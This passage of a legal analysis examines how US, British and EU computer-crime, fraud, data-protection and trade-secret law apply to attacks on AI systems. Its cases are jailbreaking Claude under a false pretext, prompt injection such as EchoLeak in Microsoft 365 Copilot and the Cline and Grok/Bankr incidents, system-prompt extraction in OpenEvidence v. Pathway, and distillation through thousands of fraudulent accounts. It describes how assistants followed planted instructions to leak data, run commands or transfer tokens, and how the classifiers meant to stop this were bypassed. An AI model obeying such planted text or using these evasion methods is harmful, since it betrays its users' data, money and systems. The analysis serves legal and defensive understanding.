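Kilovaty admits that the distinction is hard to apply to AI and suggests that courts might instead consider the user's state of mind and how dangerous the content is. An offence based on those factors might be sensible, but it would be new. The broadest CFAA offence applies in the same way whether the user obtains a recipe or working malware, and only Congress can change that.

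### What areas does a model have?

Albert and colleagues question whether account holders would be liable, mainly because it is unclear how the "areas" in *Van Buren* apply to a language model. The Court's examples were files, folders and databases, which have no obvious equivalent in a language model. If the prompt box is one area and the model behind it another, a user who gets forbidden information out of the model may have crossed from an open area into a closed one.

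But if exceeding authorisation means entering a closed area, the user may never have done so. Albert and colleagues compare the user to a thief who stays outside a house, talks through the closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Deceiving people in this way can be illegal, but the CFAA rarely applies.

Albert and colleagues also point to a passage near the end of *Van Buren* that favours prosecutors. There the Court describes the offence as obtaining information located in off-limits areas, which a person could do without entering them. A court that relied on this wording might hold that even a simple filter puts information off limits.

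The way models work favours the narrower reading. Claude has no separate part that holds attack plans, and the same model that helps a company test its defences also produces the code that breaks into somebody else's network. Researchers can identify which parts of a model's weights have most to do with safe or unsafe behaviour, so a provider could try to call those parts areas, but they belong to one program that every customer is allowed to run. A system prompt is a better candidate for an area because it is a distinct piece of text that the operator has chosen to withhold.

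If courts thought of a model as a powerful database, liability seems more likely to shrink than to expand, contrary to what Albert and colleagues suggest. The database in *Van Buren* was a single area, and an officer who could enter it could look up anything it contained without violating the CFAA.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), a computer scientist and a law professor, are the clearest opponents of Kilovaty's view. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, they call it "a stretch" to describe such prompting as hacking. They separate two complaints that people often confuse. Someone who uses a model's output to break into another site may well violate the CFAA, but the crime is the break-in. When a user gets an answer that the provider wanted to withhold, the user has asked questions and received replies, without faking a password or bypassing what Henderson and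 Lemley consider a real code restriction.

Henderson and Lemley add that safeguards are so brittle that people get past them by accident in ordinary use. A defender of Kilovaty could reply that a weak safeguard still counts as a barrier, and that the intent requirement protects people who get past it accidentally. But a model may also refuse a request and then answer the same one a minute later. If a refusal closes the gate, a user might commit a federal crime just by repeating the request. A password check gives much clearer notice of the limit.

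Their argument is weaker when applied to classifiers. A separate program that blocks requests is a code restriction in the ordinary sense, even if it checks a request's content and not the user's identity. A provider whose classifier had repeatedly blocked a user could make a stronger CFAA claim than one that relied only on the model's training.

GTG-1002's lie is a poor test case for Kilovaty's theory because it resembles what Van Buren did. Claude would help with security tests, and an honest tester could have made many of the same requests. The group's requests were improper because of who made them and why, just as Van Buren ran an ordinary search for a forbidden reason. If the operators had their own working accounts, an American court would probably find that lying to Claude was not a separate CFAA offence. The result could change if a provider reserved such work for vetted testers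 and a spy signed in as one of them.

### The same facts in Britain and the European Union

British and European courts would start from different definitions. The table compares the basic access offences, assuming that the group opened its own accounts.

| Question | US: CFAA | UK: Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | EU: Directive 2013/40, minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the user get past a barrier? | Yes, though the Supreme Court has not said what kinds count | No | Yes, a security measure |
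| Must the user obtain information? | Yes | No, intending to gain access is enough | No, access is enough |
| Can breaking the terms of use be enough? | Undecided | Possibly, if the user knows that the owner does not consent | No, according to the preamble |
| Was lying to Claude an offence? | Probably not | Arguably | Probably not |

The British Act applies only to conduct with a significant link to the United Kingdom, so suppose the operators had worked from London. Under the Act, running a program counts as gaining access to it, so every prompt to Claude would count as access and the court would not have to divide the model into areas. The court would ask whether someone entitled to control access had consented to access of that kind. Claude's answers would not count as consent, because only a person can give it.

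Two older cases suggest how a court might decide. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), two police officers had the national police computer searched for private reasons. The High Court held that this was not an offence under section 1, and the US Supreme Court later reached a similar result in *Van Buren*. Two years after *Bignell*, the House of Lords considered an American Express employee who was technically able to open any customer's account but had permission to open only those assigned to her. It held that opening the others was unauthorised. The Lords criticised the reasoning in *Bignell* but thought the result was probably right.

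A defence lawyer would rely on *Bignell* to argue that Anthropic had agreed to let the operators use Claude, whatever their purpose, while a prosecutor would rely on the later case to argue that Anthropic had never agreed to let them use it for attacks. The operators' false story shows that they knew this, so the prosecutor has a better chance than in the United States. The maximum sentence is two years under section 1, or five years under section 2 if the person intended to commit a further serious offence.

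Section 3, which carries up to ten years in prison, covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or program, or is reckless about doing so, even if the impairment is temporary. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a section 3 case against a teenager who had sent a former employer about five million emails, the High Court held that a company consents to receiving ordinary email but not email meant to disrupt its system.

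A prosecutor could therefore argue that Anthropic had not consented to deceptive prompts and that defeating a safeguard impairs the program. The second claim is weak because Claude went on working normally for the group and for everybody else. A charge under the CFAA's damage offence would fail for much the same reason, since Albert and colleagues expect courts to find damage mainly where an attack disrupts the system or affects other users.

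The EU directive does not define the security measure that an offender must infringe. An identity check at sign-up would surely count. A trained refusal protects the public from what the model might produce, but does little to keep intruders out of Anthropic's computers. A classifier looks more like a security feature, but it too controls what an authorised user receives. Given the directive's preamble, a prosecutor could not rely on Anthropic's usage policy alone. The better charge would concern how the group opened its accounts, if it evaded Anthropic's checks to do so.

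Member states may go further than the directive. The French offence covers anyone who fraudulently enters a computer system and does not mention a security measure. German law requires the offender to overcome special protection, but the protection need not be strong. In 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for entering a company's database with a password found in the company's own software. A German court might therefore accept a weak safeguard as special protection if its purpose was to control access.

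### Fraud as another route

Lying to get something is more typical of fraud than of hacking. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) raises the possibility that feeding false information to a model to test its limits could be fraud, even when researchers do it. Under England's Fraud Act 2006, a false statement counts even if the person makes it to an automated system, so a fraud case would not fail just because the person lied to a machine.

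However, both the English offence and the US wire fraud statute concern money or other property. The group obtained the use of a service from Anthropic, and may well have paid the normal price for it. The secrets it wanted belonged to the organisations it attacked. Fraud law would be more useful against people who lie to a model to avoid paying or to get a refund.

### The nearest ruling

No court appears to have decided by late 2026 whether jailbreaking a model from one's own account violates any of these computer-crime laws. The closest decision came in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser, whose assistant could enter customers' password-protected Amazon accounts and buy things for them. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself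 as an AI agent and broke the site's terms. A district court in California ordered a preliminary injunction in March 2026, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, even if its customers had.

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. It held that, on the facts before it, the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's site. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) points out that the result may depend on how a product works, particularly whether the user's device or the AI company's own system communicates with the website.

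Under this reasoning, the operators of the espionage campaign, rather than Anthropic, would be responsible for entering the victims' computers. Claude Code normally runs on the user's machine, and Anthropic says the group sent its commands through dedicated testing systems.

The decision does not help settle whether lying to Claude makes access unauthorised. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the judges never reached the question of authorisation, because they had found that Perplexity did not access the site. They also ruled early in the case, before any trial. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, and has not yet ruled on whether a safeguard inside a model counts as a closed gate.

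## Instructions planted by outsiders: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that somebody else's AI system reads. Unlike a person who jailbreaks Claude from a paid account, who is Anthropic's customer, this attacker may have no dealings with the provider. The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft fixed before anyone is known to have used it against a real company.

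### The flaw and the repair

Copilot works inside programs such as Outlook and Teams. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the emails and files that the employee has permission to open and uses what it finds to write an answer. Researchers at the company Aim Security found that a stranger could exploit this by emailing the employee instructions disguised as ordinary business text. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, it could follow the instructions and put confidential information in its answer, in a form that the employee's software would automatically send to the attacker.

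The employee did not have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the leak would have looked like a broken link or image. Microsoft had expected such attacks and had given Copilot a classifier to detect planted instructions and a filter to remove outside links from its answers, but researchers got past both.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft finished the repair in May, on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

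INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* reproduces a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The lower score reflects a serious loss of confidentiality but no loss of integrity or availability, a distinction that matters under the CFAA.

### Two attacks in 2026

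Cline makes an AI assistant for programmers. In December 2025 it began using Claude to sort the bug reports posted on its GitHub page, and it let Claude run commands while doing so. Anybody with a GitHub account could post a report containing instructions for Claude. The security researcher Adnan Khan warned Cline on 1 January 2026, but the company did not act until Khan published the flaw 39 days later. In its *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline admits that it then tried to revoke the credentials the flaw had exposed, but deleted the wrong one.

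On 17 February an unknown attacker used the remaining code to publish an unauthorised update to one of Cline's programs. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they had not asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that Khan had tested the flaw only on a copy of the project. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data, so the harm was limited to unwanted software and the work of removing it, but the same route could have delivered malware.

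In May, an attack through Grok, xAI's chatbot, led to a loss of cryptocurrency. Grok replies to people publicly on the social network X, and its X account also controlled a cryptocurrency wallet that the company Bankr had created for it. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, a user got Grok to decode a message and relay it to Bankr's trading bot, which followed it and transferred 3 billion tokens, then worth about $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives a lower value in its title and reports that about 80% of the funds were returned. The attack was only partly indirect, because the user addressed Grok openly and only Bankr's bot received the order through another system.

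Attempts are easier to find than proven losses. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents pay in cryptocurrency, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. In October, another company, Barracuda, found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*).

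### How this differs from a jailbreak

In a jailbreak, the user has permission to use the model, and the legal dispute is about whether a safeguard limits that permission. A stranger using EchoLeak would have had no permission to see any of the target company's files, and the victim would have been the employee who did. Copilot acts with the employee's permissions, so it can open those files without breaking into anything.

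Even Henderson and Lemley's narrow reading of *Van Buren*, which excludes most jailbreaks, covers people who gain unauthorised access by hacking. It therefore supports a case against someone who reaches a company's files through its AI assistant.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), which sets out a test for AI agents, distinguishes an injection attack from an ordinary lie by who has authority over the decision. Suppose a shop tells its assistant to approve refunds only if the courier's record shows damage. A customer's message that gets the assistant to ignore the record is an injection. If the shop had asked only for the customer's stated reason, a false claim of damage would be an ordinary lie. This distinction could help courts because it depends on what the user let outsiders decide, not on whether a sentence looks like an instruction.

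The offence that fits best depends on what the planted text makes the assistant do.

| What the assistant does | CFAA access offences | CFAA transmission offence | UK Computer Misuse Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends confidential files to an outsider | Good argument | Weak, because the files stay intact | Section 1 fits |
| Deletes the user's files | Weak, because the outsider obtains no information | Fits | Section 3 fits |
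| Sends an email in the user's name | Weak, unless it reveals information | Arguable | Section 3 probably fits |
| Transfers the user's money | Arguable, as access to further a fraud | Weak | Section 1 is arguable, but the Fraud Act may fit better |

### Access through an unwitting assistant

Khanna doubts that the CFAA's access offences cover planted instructions, both because the attacker never passes through a gate and because a machine cannot have criminal intent. The argument about intent is weak, since a court would look for intent in the person who wrote the instructions. Under a general federal rule, anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves is punishable as if they had done it. Prosecutors use this rule against people who act through innocent go-betweens.

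They could also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread across the early internet, partly through a flaw in an email program. Many computers accepted email from strangers, but the court held that Morris had not used the email program for its intended function and had found an unauthorised way in. Similarly, an email written to steer Copilot is not an ordinary use of email.

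A defendant would cite *Pulte Homes v. LIUNA* (2011), in which a union flooded a building company with calls and emails. Another appeals court rejected the claim of unauthorised access because the company let the public contact it. By that reasoning, the sender was allowed to email Copilot's user, and Copilot carried out the remaining steps. The prosecutor's best reply is that the charge concerns the user's company files, which the public could not open.

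The Ninth Circuit decided that Amazon's customers, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon's site. By the same reasoning, an employee who asks Copilot a question might be the person accessing the files, with full permission, which would weaken the access charge. But Amazon's customers wanted the assistant to shop for them, whereas an employee who asks for a summary of last week's meetings has not asked Copilot to send anything to a stranger. The access charge therefore looks stronger than Khanna suggests, though it remains untested.

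Khanna proposes amending the Act so that exceeding authorised access includes making an authorised system act outside its user's objectives. The amendment would cover EchoLeak, but it might also cover a shop that uses its web page to urge AI assistants to recommend its products.

British law applies more easily here because section 1 covers causing a computer to perform a function, so the attacker need not operate the computer directly. Under the EU directive, Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions, unlike a trained refusal, should count as a security measure because it was meant to protect customers' data from outsiders.

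The attacker may also be a business rival. Kilpatrick warns that one side in a dispute could hide text in a letter so that the other side's AI review tool misses problems or discloses confidential information. If the tool discloses a trade secret, the victim has a good claim, because US federal law treats electronic espionage as an improper way to acquire one. If the tool misses a bad clause, the sender has taken no data and damaged no computer, so the victim would have to argue that the hidden text was a form of deceit.

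### Is plain text a command, and what counts as damage?

The CFAA's transmission offence, section 1030(a)(5)(A), requires damage but not access. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) notes that the offence applies equally to insiders and outsiders.

The offender must transmit a "program, information, code, or command", and Khanna questions whether ordinary language counts as any of these. There is an argument for "command", since Microsoft described EchoLeak as "AI command injection", but a court does not have to follow a technical label. Ordinary language fits "information" more easily, because any English sentence contains some information. In *Pulte*, the court let the company pursue a claim under this offence even though the union had sent ordinary messages for people to read.

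Transmission is also harder to show when the text is on a web page, because its author does not send it to anyone in particular. Khanna adds that the text reaches the victim's computer only through the agent's own decisions. But the offence covers causing a transmission, and someone who writes a page for AI agents to visit intends the agents' computers to fetch it. Courts have also accepted transmission by physical means, such as a USB stick.

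Damage is the greater obstacle, because the Act defines it as impaired integrity or availability of data or systems. EchoLeak would have copied information and left the original unchanged. In *Shurgard v. Safeguard* (2000), a federal court in Washington State held that secretly copying trade secrets impaired their integrity even though no data had changed. Many later courts have declined to follow that ruling.

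*Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) suggests that when somebody fools a bank's AI system with an altered image, the bank's lost money could count as damage under the Act. This confuses damage with loss, which the Act defines separately. A computer that accurately records an unwanted payment is still working. The same problem would arise with the tokens taken through Grok. Wire fraud is a more natural charge there because the tokens are property, but a prosecutor would have to show that the user deceived somebody and did not merely give an order that a bot accepted.

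Deleting files is clearly damage. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, jokes that people worried about litigation could email themselves an attachment that instructs a document-review AI to delete all their messages. It supposes that this would probably not violate the CFAA if they sent the email from their work account to their own Gmail. But the transmission offence might well apply if the AI system followed the instruction, because they would have permission to send the email but nobody would have authorised the deletion. Destroying evidence is also a separate crime.

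Section 3 of the British Act covers more kinds of harm, including impairing the reliability of data, and it expressly applies to causing an act to be done. In *Zezev* (2002), an extradition case, the High Court held that making a computer record a false sender for a message affected the reliability of its data. An assistant that sends an email in its user's name on a stranger's instructions would have much the same effect. A silent leak is harder to bring under section 3, but section 1 covers it.

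### When a leak is a notifiable breach

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a personal data breach includes any breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data, however the disclosure happens, so a leak through an assistant counts. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data (the controller) must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring controllers to notify regulators only of high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours.

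A company that uses Copilot is normally the controller of its employees' and customers' data. Microsoft is normally its processor, which handles the data on the company's behalf and must tell the company about a breach without undue delay. The company therefore has the duty to notify the regulator, but it may be poorly placed to notice a leak that looks like a broken image. Its 72 hours to notify start only once it is reasonably certain that a breach has happened.

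As far as anyone knows, EchoLeak triggered no duty to notify, because nobody used the flaw to obtain data. If a customer found in its logs that Copilot had sent a stranger a list of employees' illnesses, the GDPR would require the customer to notify the regulator and almost certainly the employees. The GDPR would not apply if Copilot had sent only the design of a new engine, however valuable the design was.

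A provider that offers an agent directly to consumers is more likely to be the controller itself. In November 2026 researchers showed that a single malicious web page could expose the private chats of users of Meta's agent Muse (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*). If an attacker did this to European users, Meta would probably have to notify the regulator.

### Is obedience a vulnerability?

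The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

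The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A model's tendency to follow instructions in text it was only supposed to read easily meets this definition, but treating the tendency itself as the vulnerability would have odd results. Khanna quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'", so a manufacturer might never have a complete fix to report. From December 2027 the Act will also require products to reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, a requirement that, read literally, could rule out any assistant that reads outside text.

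It makes more sense to treat each exploitable route as a vulnerability, including the data the assistant can reach and how that data can get out. Security researchers already catalogue flaws this way. EchoLeak has its own catalogue number, and Microsoft could close that route without fixing the underlying tendency.

Even on this narrower reading, manufacturers would not have to report a flaw like EchoLeak today. The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability without the system owner's permission, so a researcher's demonstration is not enough. The Cline incident would have been a stronger candidate for reporting if it had happened after September, because manufacturers must also report severe incidents, including those that could put malicious code on users' machines.

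The Act generally leaves out stand-alone cloud services, such as a chatbot that people open in a browser. It covers remote processing only if a product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer is responsible for developing it. The Act can therefore cover a model when people use it through the provider's phone app but not when they use it in a browser. EchoLeak's catalogue entry is labelled "exclusively-hosted-service", which suggests that the Act doesn't cover Copilot, but Microsoft also builds Copilot into programs that people install. When an operator's app relies on another company's model, the app is a product, but the Act may not cover the model.

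The Act also exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, as well as medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment, which have their own EU rules. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires many cloud providers to report significant incidents, but not exploited weaknesses that have caused no such incident.

### Who bears the loss

The attacker is liable in principle, but victims often cannot identify the attacker or recover the money. The loss then falls on the provider, the operator or the user, and contracts usually leave most of it with the customer. Contracts for business cloud software commonly make customers responsible for how they set up the service, exclude liability for lost profits and cap the provider's liability at about a year's fees. Suppose a firm pays $30 a month for each of 200 employees to use an assistant, which comes to $72,000 a year. If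 a leak costs the firm $2 million, that cap leaves it with at least $1,928,000 of the loss. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap for data breaches. Consumers cannot negotiate, though unfair terms may be unenforceable against them under British and EU law.

A contract between companies cannot take away the rights of the people whose data leaked. Under the GDPR, they can claim compensation from the controller, and from the processor if it broke its own duties. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate, though a leak alone does not prove it was inadequate.

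Khanna wants US law to impose a duty of reasonable care on businesses that deploy AI agents. The proposal follows a 2003 settlement in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, held the clothing company Guess responsible for failing to guard against SQL injection. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by keeping commands separate from data, but Reddy and Gujral explain that natural language allows no equally dependable check. It would be unfair to call a business careless merely because its assistant obeyed planted text.

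A court could more fairly consider what the business had allowed the assistant to do. Cline concedes that letting an AI system run commands while it read strangers' text effectively gave every GitHub user the same power. Cline also left a specific warning unanswered for more than five weeks. A court could find Cline careless in both respects without deciding how well a model ought to resist planted instructions.

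## Copying a model by questioning it: OpenEvidence v. Pathway and the distillation campaigns

Attackers who plant instructions for somebody else's AI system mostly want the user's data or money. Others target the company behind a model, questioning the model to get its confidential instructions or copy its skill. In 2025 a medical AI company sued a rival for allegedly trying to get its chatbot to reveal its system prompt. In 2026 Anthropic accused four Chinese companies of collecting nearly 45 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. The accused companies allegedly typed questions into a service that exists to answer them, rather than copying files from a server, which makes it hard to say what they took.

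### The borrowed medical identity

OpenEvidence runs a chatbot that uses medical research to answer doctors' questions. Members of the public may ask it two questions a week. Health professionals get unlimited free use of a more powerful version after registering with a National Provider Identifier (NPI), the ten-digit number the US government assigns to health-care providers.

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Louis Mullie, a co-founder of the Canadian company Pathway Medical, registered for OpenEvidence in September 2024 with the National Provider Identifier (NPI) of a real medical professional in Florida. On 9 November, Mullie allegedly sent the chatbot dozens of messages asking for its system prompt, many of them disguised as medical questions. On 19 December, OpenEvidence's lawyers told Pathway to stop. OpenEvidence says Pathway came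 back once more while OpenEvidence's engineers were blocking the accounts.

OpenEvidence sued Pathway in federal court in Massachusetts in February 2025. It claimed theft of trade secrets, violations of the CFAA and Section 1201, breach of its terms of use, and unfair competition under state law. It accepted that AI companies may test each other's products, as a drinks maker might taste a competitor's soda, but argued that extracting a system prompt was like sneaking onto the competitor's premises to get the recipe.

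### Pathway's defence

Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) makes the simple argument that Pathway got nothing, and that the whole episode was one 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the questions were outside its scope. OpenEvidence's complaint quoted Mullie's questions but left out the answers. It alleged, without direct evidence, that Pathway had obtained at least fragments of the system prompt, perhaps through disguised accounts. If the known account had received the prompt, OpenEvidence would have had good reason to tell the court.

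Pathway argued that a failed attempt is not misappropriation, the civil wrong in trade-secret law. That is a good answer to a claim for damages, but a court can also forbid a threatened misappropriation, and the separate federal crime of stealing trade secrets covers attempts.

Pathway answered the CFAA claim by arguing that OpenEvidence's website was open to the public. This argument is weaker than it looks, because at two questions a week a member of the public would have needed twelve weeks to send two dozen messages, and would have been questioning a less powerful model. The NPI check did restrict access, but only weakly, because anyone can look up an NPI in a public register. Pathway added that Mullie had given a real name and email address, and that OpenEvidence's technical lead of engineering had registered with Pathway as a doctor. That registration would not excuse Mullie, but it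 would have made it awkward for OpenEvidence to call the practice hacking.

Pathway also argued that the terms of use did not bind visitors who never clicked to accept them. But Mullie had registered, so that argument would depend on what the sign-up page showed. Pathway could cite *Power v. Connectweb* on Section 1201. In that 2024 decision, the same Massachusetts court held that using a valid password without permission is not circumvention.

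The court never had to choose between these arguments. Doximity, another medical technology company, bought Pathway, and on 23 October 2025 OpenEvidence withdrew the suit but kept the right to refile it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence planned to pursue the allegations in a suit it had already filed against Doximity. It settled a similar case against Veracity Health that autumn, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026) reports that the Doximity case also settled a year later.

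### When a chatbot knows the secret

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and others cannot readily discover it by proper means. A system prompt that a chatbot reveals to anyone who asks would meet neither condition.

A chatbot that normally refuses is a harder case. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide whose Massachusetts chapter comes from lawyers at Weil, Gotshal & Manges, compares the system prompt to a program's source code, the version that programmers write and read. A company can sell millions of copies of a program while keeping its source code secret, because customers receive only a machine-readable version that is difficult to translate back. A chatbot gives its system prompt less protection, because it uses the prompt in every conversation, the prompt is in the same language the customer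 uses, and developers have trained the chatbot to be helpful.

Trade secret law requires only reasonable measures to protect a secret, so one successful extraction should not end the protection. OpenEvidence had forbidden extraction in its terms, trained its model to resist it, and shown the system prompt to only a handful of employees. Chambers suggests that courts may come to expect more, such as testing the chatbot against extraction, keeping logs, and separating sensitive instructions from the part that talks to users. Separating the instructions would often be the best evidence of reasonable measures, because a company that puts a valuable formula in a system prompt when it could have kept it elsewhere has taken an avoidable risk.

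A closely guarded text is a trade secret only if its contents are valuable. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, so a text does not qualify merely because it is a system prompt. OpenEvidence called its prompt a "crown jewel" but did not show it to the court, even under seal, or explain which parts gave the company an advantage. Pathway's objection to this was probably its strongest point on trade secrets after the lack of any successful extraction.

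A trade secret can also stay protected after a leak to one competitor, because others still don't know it. If somebody posts it online and it spreads, the owner can still sue the person who took it improperly but can no longer stop others from using it.

### Improper means or reverse engineering

If Mullie had succeeded, OpenEvidence would then have had to show that the means were improper. The statute's examples of improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. The statute expressly permits reverse engineering, or working out from a finished product how its maker built it.

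The false NPI looks like misrepresentation. But OpenEvidence would need to connect that lie to the secret, and Pathway said that Mullie could have typed the same messages into the public version. The disguised questions are a less convincing example, because engineers often feed artificial inputs to a product, such as a chatbot, to see how it responds.

A breach of the terms of use might also make the means improper, and Chambers thinks courts may well agree. The statute, however, mentions a duty to maintain secrecy, which an employee who has seen the formula owes. A customer's promise not to look for the formula is different, because the customer can break it without betraying any confidence.

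OpenEvidence's best precedent might have been *DuPont v. Christopher*, a 1970 case in which two photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant. They broke no aviation rule and did not trespass. The federal appeals court still held their methods improper, because DuPont could have hidden the plant only by paying for an enormous temporary roof. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot, since no company can make one completely resistant to tricks. But the court was applying Texas law, and the later federal statute does not treat "any other lawful means" of acquiring a secret as improper.

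The fairest line would depend on what the questioner had to do to get access and what the product was built to reveal. A user who signed up honestly and asks a chatbot about its instructions is close to a reverse engineer, while a competitor who impersonates a real doctor and returns after a warning is much closer to a spy.

### Forty-five million exchanges

Distillation requires a large number of a model's answers, but no single secret. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese laboratories, which allegedly used fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

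The laboratories mainly wanted Claude's ability to write code, use software tools and reason through long tasks. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria and rewrite replies to politically sensitive questions to pass Chinese censorship. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

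Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers. These companies run large networks of accounts and mix the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

Anthropic described the largest alleged campaign in a letter to two senators dated 10 June 2026. It said that operators linked to Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. Euronext reports that they used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. They focused on software engineering and on long tasks that a model carries out by itself, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

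Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce later responded to similar American accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released in July. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and said that distillation is widespread in both countries. The second statement is true of distillation in general, but it does not address the allegation about false accounts.

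Almost all the public evidence comes from the companies that say they are victims. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it has not published the underlying records. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports sanctions but concedes that no outsider has shown how much any Chinese laboratory's progress depends on distillation.

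### Why the accounts are hard to spot

Dividing the exchanges by the accounts shows why a provider cannot find these campaigns by looking for unusually busy customers.

| Announcement | Companies accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 |

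The Alibaba campaign lasted 45 days, so each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day. A programmer working with Claude could easily exceed that in a morning. If Anthropic had limited every account to ten exchanges a day, the operators could still have collected as many answers by using 64,000 accounts, and many paying customers would have found the service useless.

Testing each account separately also produces too many false alarms. If a provider had 20 million accounts and its detector wrongly flagged one honest account in a thousand, about 20,000 honest customers would be flagged, nearly as many as there were fraudulent accounts in the Alibaba campaign.

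Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, matching timing and thousands of variations on the same request. This takes time, and since 1,000 examples can be enough for distillation, an average account in the Alibaba campaign could have gathered a useful set before anyone noticed. A provider would also find it difficult to present its case in court, because no individual request looks improper and requests from the reseller's honest customers are mixed in with the rest.

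### Nobody quite owns the answers

Copyright offers very little protection against distillation. A distiller never copies the model weights. The model's answers, like the pictures in the Storm-2139 case, generally have no copyright in the United States, and providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually assign whatever rights they have in an answer to the customer.

Trade-secret law poses a similar problem, because a provider can hardly call an answer secret after sending it to a customer. The provider's best argument comes from *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Compulife offered free life-insurance quotes online, and a rival used a program to collect tens of millions of them. The federal appeals court held that the collection as a whole could still be a trade secret, and that collecting so much of it by machine could be improper, even though anyone could lawfully request a single quote. Anthropic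 could make the same argument about 28.8 million exchanges. But Compulife's rival was reconstructing an existing database piece by piece, whereas Claude generates its answers on request, and a court might decide that a model's general skill is not "information" that anyone can steal.

Providers are left with their terms of use, which commonly forbid customers from training competing models on the answers. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce such terms. If copyright law leaves the answers free for anyone to use, a court may hold that a standard contract cannot take that freedom away. A federal judge in California used similar reasoning in 2024 when dismissing claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites.

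Even if the terms are valid, the reseller, not the laboratory, agrees to them when opening the accounts, so Anthropic would first have to prove that the reseller was acting for the laboratory. It would then have to prove how much money it lost, which is difficult if the reseller paid the normal rate. A judgment might also be worth little, because China has no treaty with the United States on enforcing civil judgments, although Chinese courts have enforced a few American ones. Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, has more to lose in an American court than a laboratory with no American business.

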